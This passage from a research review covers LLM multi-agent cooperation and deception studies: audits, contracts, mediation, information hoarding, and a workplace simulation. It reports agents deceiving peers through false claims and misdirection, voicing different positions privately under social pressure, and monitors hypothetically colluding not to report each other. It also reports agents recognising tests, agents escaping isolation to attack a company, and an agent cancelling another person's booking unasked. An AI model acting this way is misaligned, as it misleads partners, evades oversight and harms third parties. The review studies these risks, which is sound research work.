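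The welfare benefit of claims was 1.40 with no auditing and 1.61 with full auditing, so 87% of the largest benefit was present without audits. More auditing lowered welfare both with and without claims, and the benefit grew only because traders without claims lost more.

Traders without claims did badly because a rule rejected near-limit proposals that lacked claims. Every ambiguous trade obeyed the rules, so every rejection was a mistake. A risk manager that approved all of them without reading anything would have done at least as well as one that read the claims. A harder test would include near-limit trades that break the rules, since a risk manager needs the text to identify those.

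The audits also seem to have been too rare to deter a self-interested trader. Bańka and Chudziak varied the incentives while auditing 30% of proposals, so p could not exceed 30%.

| Gain from acceptance (V) | Penalty (L) | Detection probability needed | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 could have gained by lying in the first two settings, yet the risk manager accepted almost no bad trades. The model may have reported honestly by default, or it may not have inferred that lying would help. Under either explanation, a different model might behave differently.

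A further test varied the number of claims checked per audit, again with 30% of proposals audited. Audits failed 26% of the time with four checks, 22% with two, and never with one. The absence of failures with one check is surprising because, if 26% of proposals contain at least one claim that would fail, a single random check should fail at least 6.5% of the time, or in about 20 of the roughly 300 audits. Bad approvals were no more common with one check (0.6%), when no audits failed, than with two (1.2%) or four (1.0%).

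Bańka and Chudziak attribute their results to the deterrent effect of random spot checks. But if one claim is false, checking a single claim in 30% of cases would catch it only 7.5% of the time. A simpler explanation is that the traders' claims were mostly true and the risk manager could reject bad trades by reading those claims. An audit can also fail because a truthful claim reveals a broken limit, so a failed audit doesn't necessarily mean a trader lied.

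Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test traders writing free text without formatted claims, so the experiment can't separate the value of the format from the value of the extra information. They also write that traders exploited the lack of audits when the gain was 2 and the penalty 1, but they report results for those incentives only at the 30% audit level.

### Checking a claim about intent

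The experiment's closest equivalent to a statement of cooperative intent is the claim that a trade is a hedge. The audit could check this claim exactly because the simulator had already recorded the trader's true intent. Bańka and Chudziak list this perfect knowledge as a limitation of their study, noting that in real settings the facts may be unclear or arrive late.

A real auditor has no such record. It could check whether the trader's firm holds the position that the trade is supposed to offset, but even if it does, the trader could still be speculating. Similarly, if two agents share a pool of server time, an auditor could find out whether one of them has a large job due on Friday. An agent with no such job has less reason to take most of the pool that day, but the check can't show which of the agents with one will hold back. An agent can also change its plan after the audit.

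An auditor that infers intent from indirect evidence will sometimes accuse honest senders. Suppose it flags 70% of false claims about intent but also 20% of true ones. With V = 10 and L = 20, it has to audit about 48% of proposals to reach a detection probability of one third. An honest trader then has a 9.5% chance of being falsely accused and losing 30 points (the lost approval plus the penalty), which lowers its average earnings from 10 points to about 7.1.

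Raising the penalty doesn't help the honest trader. The auditor can audit less often, but each false accusation costs more, and the two effects cancel out. At the lowest audit rate that deters lying, the honest trader's average loss is V times the ratio of false accusations to correct ones, here 10 × 0.2/0.7, whatever the penalty. The loss falls only if the auditor has better evidence about intent.

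### Changing the game instead of reading the partner

Some mechanisms make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents without requiring them to judge each other's motives. *CoopEval* compares several such mechanisms using the same six models, each told to maximise its own points.

With repetition, the same agents play again with 80% probability after each round, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds. An agent that defects risks losing its partner's later cooperation.

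With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see their new partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

With mediation, an agent can delegate its choice to a mediator that follows a public rule. The rule determines what the mediator does on behalf of the delegating agents, based on how many agents delegate.

In a contract, agents attach a payment to each action, so defectors might have to compensate the others. The payments apply only if all the agents sign, and the experiment's software then enforces them.

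For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposes a rule or a set of payments, and then the agents vote on which proposal to use.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower number gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, and the other decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The table below scales payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs.

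| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
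| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either contracts or mediation.

A contract can make the partner's intent irrelevant. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 could sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other player 3 points.

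| Own action under the contract | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the partner does, and defecting always earns less, so the receiver no longer needs to estimate how likely its partner is to cooperate.

A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting itself. If its partner doesn't delegate, both choices earn the same. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, but an agent still has to notice this. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. With mediation, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85.

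*CoopEval* also simulated populations in which the models that earned more became more common. Average scores then rose to 0.99 or higher with repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism.

The reputation mechanisms require agents to infer the most about their partners, and they performed worst. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their reasoning, far more often than under the other mechanisms. Agents even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

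*CoopEval* proves that cooperation can be stable under repetition, fuller reputation records, mediation and contracts, so the differences in scores come from how well the models used these mechanisms. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediation are easier for models to use because they state clearly how the incentives have changed, while models have to interpret reputation records. He also warns that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism. For example, a reputation system might do better if agents first agreed on how to judge a record.

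A contract can also favour one side, so agents that no longer need to judge their partner's intentions still need to check the terms carefully. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's average has a wide margin of error (0.62), so the loss may be due to chance, but *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

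### Contracts that agents negotiate

The contracts in *CoopEval* consist of one number per action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets agents negotiate more detailed terms. Two copies of the same model move across a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each player starts with mostly one colour of chip, so it often needs the other's help to reach its goal. The players can promise to give up chips for each other's later moves, but they don't have to keep these promises.

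Without contracts, agents failed to keep between 1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 94% (Qwen-3-30B) of their promises. These failures aren't all betrayals, since an agent may have run out of chips by the time its partner needs one.

Wyse and colleagues then let agents agree on a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the negotiated terms into a list of squares showing who would give chips to whom. Both players had to approve the list, and software then transferred the chips automatically. In another version, the contract was the text of the negotiation, and the judge read it at every turn to decide whether it covered the next move.

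On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached their goals in 79% of games with the list, 61% with no contract and 46% with the negotiation text. The text contracts did worse than no contract even though they covered as many squares as the lists, about 2.6 per game. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to make other deals. With text contracts, they proposed fewer than half as many of these deals (1.4 per game, compared with 3.0). Players cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of refusals with text contracts and 74% with lists. A written agreement apparently led players to believe they had settled more than they had.

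The benefits also depended on bargaining position. On boards where only one player needed help, the list contracts raised that player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the other's, so the stronger player had little to gain from signing. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each type of contract. All six models played only against copies of themselves, so the experiment doesn't test how these contracts work between different models.

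### What a contract cannot cover

A contract can attach payments only to actions that somebody can observe. The software records every action in *CoopEval* and every move in the board game. In the task-sharing experiment by Yadav, Black and Sourbut, a contract could require an agent to answer every request for information, but it would be harder to enforce a clause requiring the agent to volunteer useful information its partner didn't know to ask for.

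Wyse and colleagues point out that precise contracts may work less well where agents can't foresee every outcome. The players in their study could see the whole board before negotiating. Two agents sharing a group of servers might agree on how much time each may use on Friday without agreeing on what to do if half the servers fail on Thursday.

Enforcement requires an authority that both sides accept and something of value to transfer. Enforcement can also sustain harmful agreements. For example, two AI monitors that have agreed not to report each other could use a contract to punish whichever one reports first. Tewolde lists deceptive partners and this kind of collusion among the problems that tests of these mechanisms must still address.

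Signing a contract reveals little about an agent's intent. Under the 3-point contract above, an exploiter earns 3 by signing and cooperating, versus 1 if both players defect without a contract. It therefore has as much reason to sign as a conditional cooperator does, and both will then behave the same way. Their partner can rely on either while the contract applies, but it still doesn't know which would help when the machines fail on Thursday.

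## Whether results from games hold in other settings

In most experiments so far, agents knew the payoffs, chose from a few actions and followed an instruction to maximise their own points. An agent that trades shares or plans a week's work for its owner usually gets a looser instruction and no table of payoffs. It can also decide what to write and whether to write at all.

### When agents can stay silent

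Most of the broken announcements in *When Agents Lie* were premeditated, but every agent had to announce an action in every round, so one that planned to defect couldn't stay silent. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether that premeditation came from the models or from the procedure. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulation that presented their goals as a story. They could write to each other freely, and no prompt mentioned strategy or deception.

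Deceptive messages still made up 28.65% of all messages when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 21.65% when the goals competed and 19.31% when they were mixed. Aligned agents have little to gain by misleading each other, so some of these messages may have been careless statements rather than attempts at exploitation. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from early to late rounds as resources ran down, whereas several of the commitment-breaking rates in *When Agents Lie* fell over time.

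These rates are per message, so they don't count cases where an agent hides something by not writing. Competitive agents often stopped communicating and hoarded resources. If aligned agents wrote at 90 of 100 opportunities and competitive agents at 40, the rates above would give about 26 deceptive messages from the aligned agents and about 9 from the competitive ones. That is a threefold difference, although the rates per message differ by only a third. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gap between aligned and competitive agents of 0.65 standard deviations per message and 2.22 per opportunity.

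Of the rounds that the researchers classified as either premeditated or impulsive, about 19% were premeditated for aligned agents, compared with 80% for competitive ones. In 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds, the agent sent no deceptive message because it planned to withhold something instead. A receiver that judged its peers by how many of their messages were false would have trusted the agents that withheld things more than the agents that shared its goals.

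### Markets with public comments and private notes

Withholding information is easier to study when researchers know exactly what each agent could have told the others. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three agents private clues about whether a company would meet a profit target. The agents took turns trading a security that paid 1 if the company met the target and 0 if it did not. An automated market maker adjusted the price after each trade, so the price could be read as the market's probability that the company would meet the target.

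At every turn, an agent wrote a private justification that it could read later. In half of the market designs, it could also post a public comment. The three agents' clues together always determined the answer, so truthful comments would have been enough to find the right price. But an agent that reveals its clue before its last trade gives up some of the profit from knowing more than the others.

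The first 1,772 markets ran in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The typical market ended with a probability of almost 1 for the correct answer in the two easier versions of the game, 0.73 in the third, and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. In the hardest version, each agent saw two of the three clues, and the security paid only if exactly two of the three were positive.

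Allowing public comments had no detectable effect on average accuracy across the four versions. Economic theory predicts this for perfectly rational traders, because they can work out each other's clues from the prices. But the agents failed to work out the clues in the harder versions, where honest comments could have helped them.

Galanis reports that agents hoarded information in 99% of markets, based on public comments that were much shorter than their private justifications and differed in content. Length is a weak measure of hoarding because an agent can reveal its clue in one short sentence, so Galanis also had an AI judge assess how much of the agent's clue each comment revealed. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the game were about to end, even when it had nine rounds.

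That timing doesn't fit the incentives. In a six-round market, the first agent makes its last trade in round 4 and has nothing to lose by revealing its clue, but it was no more open then. Instructing an agent to maximise profit over all its trades also made no difference. The third agent made every trade in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so its place in the order may account for part of the pattern.

The result differs sharply from the stag hunt in which one-word messages made cooperation almost universal. There, a player that intended to cooperate gained when others understood its message. In the market, an informed agent gains from the others' ignorance, so the theory of cheap talk would predict comments that reveal little. However, the agents' candour didn't follow their incentives from one round to the next as closely as that of Taylor and Bergen's models did. A peer that expected these traders to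 be honest whenever honesty didn't hurt them would have misjudged them.

### Agreement in public and doubts off the record

An agent can also have a reason to mislead when nobody has given it anything to win. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The prompts gave each agent a role and a relationship to the other, but did not instruct it to agree, persuade or win.

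At each turn, an agent gave a public answer and an off-the-record one, choosing one of two positions each time and explaining its choice. It saw the same public history both times, and the other agent read only the public answer. The researchers ran the discussions with no extra background, with background that strengthened each agent's own position, and with background that made it risky for one agent to disagree. For example, that agent might owe its career to a sponsor or depend on its partner for a future grant.

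The first agent's public position differed from its off-the-record position in 2.8% of turns with no extra background, 0.5% when the background supported its own view, and 39.9% when disagreeing had negative consequences. In that last condition, its partner was under no such pressure, and its public and off-the-record positions differed in only 0.6% of turns. Across the ten models, rates under pressure ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 60% or higher.

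In one promotion discussion, the agent said off the record that it had publicly supported the candidate to honour its sponsor, although the evidence was still insufficient. Such explanations appeared in only some cases, but they matter because written reasoning often left out social pressure in earlier tests on single models. Here the agent stated that pressure outright once it expected nobody else to read its answer.

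Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the off-the-record answer as the agent's true belief. The agent couldn't see that answer when it wrote the public one, so a difference between them shows that the audience mattered, but not that the agent planned to deceive the audience. No vote or other action followed, so it's unknown which answer would have predicted the agent's behaviour. In *When Agents Lie*, private plans predicted actions well in some games and poorly in others.

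The finding means that an agent reading a peer's messages faces the problem of cheap talk even when the peer has no points at stake. A peer that depends on its partner may promise support whether or not it intends to give it, and the promise will look normal to the partner.

### A workplace with a hidden motive

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, studied agents that could not share everything they knew about their reasons. In a simulated company, four AI agents, each acting for one colleague, arrange the staffing of two tasks over Slack, a workplace messaging service. One task needs a data scientist and Bob, an engineer. The other needs a data scientist and Dan, a product manager. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. Neither knows that the other also refuses.

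The agents learn this from their employees' private messages, which they were told to keep confidential. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking what the real obstacle is. An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can mislead the others, reveal the secret, or refuse to explain. It can also give in and take the task with Bob. As in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the group does badly if everyone leaves the unwelcome job to somebody else.

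The main experiment ran agents on seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Of the 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

Taraz and colleagues call an agent deceptive if it acts systematically to make another agent believe something false. This includes false claims, which the agent's own information contradicts, and misdirection, in which the agent gives a true statement in place of its real reason. Of the 135 agents, none of which had been told to deceive, 41 made false claims, 66 used only misdirection and 28 did neither.

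Misdirection is a problem for the audits described in the previous section. About 62% of the deceptive agents made no specific false claim, so checking each statement against the facts would not have exposed them. In a second experiment, a colleague asked Alice for an hour at 4 p.m., the same time Bob proposed to meet. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the colleague's request and then cited it as a fixed commitment that ruled out working with Bob. The appointment was real, but when Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, agents asked the colleague to reschedule in 58 of 62 runs. To detect the deception, an auditor would have had to ask whether the agent would have moved the meeting for someone else.

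As in the simpler games, a model's honesty in one situation did not reliably predict its honesty in another. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment, but it usually used the ready-made excuse in the second experiment. Every Kimi K3 agent deceived in the main experiment, but only 2 of 10 used the excuse. The second experiment also had stricter confidentiality rules, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change.

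An instruction never to lie didn't help. Under strict confidentiality rules, 30% of agents made false claims with the instruction and 28% without it. A similar reminder had reduced false messages in some of Taylor and Bergen's models. Of the 41 workplace agents that made false claims, 20 first recognised in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of these then persuaded themselves that it was acceptable. A peer that could read the whole chain of thought would see both steps.

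### Whether the other agents noticed

Bob's agent offers a rare test of whether an agent can infer a motive its peers are concealing. The motive was present in all 70 runs, but Alice's or Carol's agent revealed it in only 32. The table shows how often Bob's agent explicitly considered in its reasoning that somebody was avoiding Bob, and how often it had not rejected the idea when it last came up.

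| What the other agents wrote | Runs | Considered the motive | Did not reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed it | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| Did not reveal it | 38 | 8 | 2 |

When the others did not reveal the motive, Bob's agent almost always missed or rejected it. In one typical run, it wondered whether Bob was hard to work with, but dropped the idea after finding that his earlier messages with both women were friendly. Because the motive was always present, the table shows how often the agent detected it, but not how often the agent would infer it when it was absent.

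Alice's and Carol's agents were more suspicious of each other. In 62 of a separate set of 82 runs with stricter confidentiality rules, one of them considered that the other's employee might also be avoiding Bob. That count comes from a search for relevant phrases and includes passing thoughts. The agents usually reasoned from their own employee's secret, which worked because both employees had the same secret. An agent with no plan to exploit anybody wouldn't have this clue when it met an exploiter.

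Inferring the motive sometimes led to cooperation. Taraz and colleagues searched 88 runs with GLM 5.3 Flash in which Alice and Carol had never discussed Bob. In four, the agents stopped competing for the other task and left the decision to Mary, the manager. In two of these, they told each other they had reasons unrelated to the work, then agreed to approach Mary together. In one, Alice's agent suspected that Carol was also avoiding Bob and wrote to her agent privately, so neither would have to explain herself in front of Bob.

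This kind of cooperation wasn't possible in the matrix games, where a player's options were fixed, so it couldn't propose a joint appeal to a manager. But such cooperation was rare, and in all four runs it left Bob's task without a data scientist. The agents had helped each other but harmed the team, as two monitors would if they agreed not to report each other's mistakes.

Knowing a peer's motive for certain didn't guarantee cooperation either. In 105 other runs, Alice's agent wrote to Carol's after reading that the two women had told each other they would not work with Bob. The agents' messages included a cooperative gesture in 74 of these runs, but in 26 they only pushed the other agent's employee towards the task with Bob. The researchers examined the reasoning behind five such messages and found that three of the agents had acknowledged the shared problem just before writing, so these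 agents had read their peer correctly but chose to protect their own employee.

All these results come from one scenario, and all the agents in a run used the same model. Taraz and colleagues don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere.

### When agents suspect a test

A deployed agent's choices affect somebody, but an agent in an experiment may realise that its choices affect nobody. It might then cooperate because that looks like the right answer, or exploit its partner because nobody will be harmed. Its stated reasons could change too, since it may write what it thinks an evaluator wants to read. In the workplace simulation, one DeepSeek agent reasoned that the expected behaviour in the test was probably to keep Alice's and Carol's reason for avoiding Bob out of the public channel.

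Perrault and Wilder counted how often models mentioned a test, simulation or artificial scenario in their reasoning or stated reasons, using 400 responses per model from the environment where agents earn credits to stay running.

| Setting | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 4% |
| Choices are public | 27% | 5% |
| Repeated evaluation | 46% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made such a reference in only 4 of its 400 responses across all settings.

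In the repeated evaluation, the prompt told every model that it was being evaluated, but most responses didn't mention this. Perrault and Wilder therefore treat the rate at which a model mentions a test as a minimum for how often it recognises one. If GLM 5.3 mentions a test in 46% of the responses in which it recognises one, and never otherwise, its baseline rate of 19% would mean that it recognised the test about 41% of the time. No similar estimate is possible for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it almost never mentioned the evaluation even when the prompt announced it. The summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude's reasoning may also have left out some mentions.

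A simple search for words about tests can also overcount awareness of a simulation. In the workplace study, a first pass picked out 3,768 sentences that seemed to show it, but Taraz and colleagues kept only 38% after checking them in context. Most of the others correctly described the agents' situation, for example by noting that a colleague's messages came from an AI assistant.

By the stricter count, 26% of all agents in the main workplace experiment treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Among the agents representing Alice and Carol, 83% of the suspicious ones deceived, compared with 74% of those that voiced no suspicion. Most of this gap arose because the two DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive than the other models. The data rule out a large effect of suspicion on deception but not a modest one, and they don't include suspicions that agents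 never wrote down.

Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which describes agents on the real internet repeatedly reasoning that they might be in a simulation. If agents treat real partners as fictional, that alone could cause bad behaviour observed in tests to recur in deployment.

### What deployed agents can read

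Researchers usually get only summaries of a closed model's reasoning. An agent dealing with another company's agent will usually get even less, just the messages addressed to it and any actions it can observe.

Markets are likely to be an early setting where AI agents interact outside games. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a US trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Such agents could influence each other through prices without sharing any reasoning.

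The best-documented exchange between agents outside a closed simulation is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a real company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that more than half of the agents had joined the attack.

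The incident suggests that agents can coordinate through messages on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about whether they can recognise an exploiter, because the agents were working on similar tasks and had no evident reason to exploit each other. Some appeared to give up their own chance of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder point out that the public evidence doesn't show whether these agents valued the others' success or expected it to serve their own goals. Only agents that valued the others' success should keep helping when interests diverge.

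Taraz and colleagues also describe a case from August 2026 in which a user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's booking. The agent exploited that member without sending a message that anyone could have judged. The user hadn't asked it to cancel the booking, so even an accurate account of his wishes would not have warned the other member.

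### Which results should carry over

Differences between what agents write for others and what they write privately will probably also appear in deployment, since they appeared in matrix games, markets, debates and the workplace, often without any instruction to deceive. The size of the difference will probably not be the same, because it changed with the model, the audience and whether the agent could stay silent. For example, how often agents break commitments in a game where every player must announce an action is weak evidence of how often an agent will break them when it can ignore the question.

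The payoff calculations should also hold wherever the payoffs are known. If a receiver loses seven times as much by trusting an exploiter as it gains by trusting a cooperator, it needs the same confidence that its partner is cooperative whether they are sharing a server pool or playing a stag hunt. But deployed agents rarely know what their partners stand to gain, and the debates suggest that a partner may also care about approval, which is not included in the payoffs.

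Messages should help most when both sides gain from being understood, as they did in the stag hunts without liars, and less in a market where one side profits from what the other doesn't know. Contracts enforced by software should keep their advantage where the software can observe the actions that matter. Audits of individual claims will probably do worse than in the trading experiment, because an agent writing freely can mislead its peers with true statements.

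In the poker and stag hunt experiments, written decisions matched actions almost perfectly, but opponents could not read those decisions, so the match is unlikely to hold for public messages. Rankings of models by honesty or cooperativeness are also unreliable outside the setting that produced them. Perrault and Wilder found that changes in framing could alter current models' behaviour dramatically. They expect developers to give future agents more stable dispositions, because an agent that works with many partners over a long period needs them. Tests in simple games would then be a better guide to how an agent behaves elsewhere, though its partners would still have to rely on the messages it chose to send.
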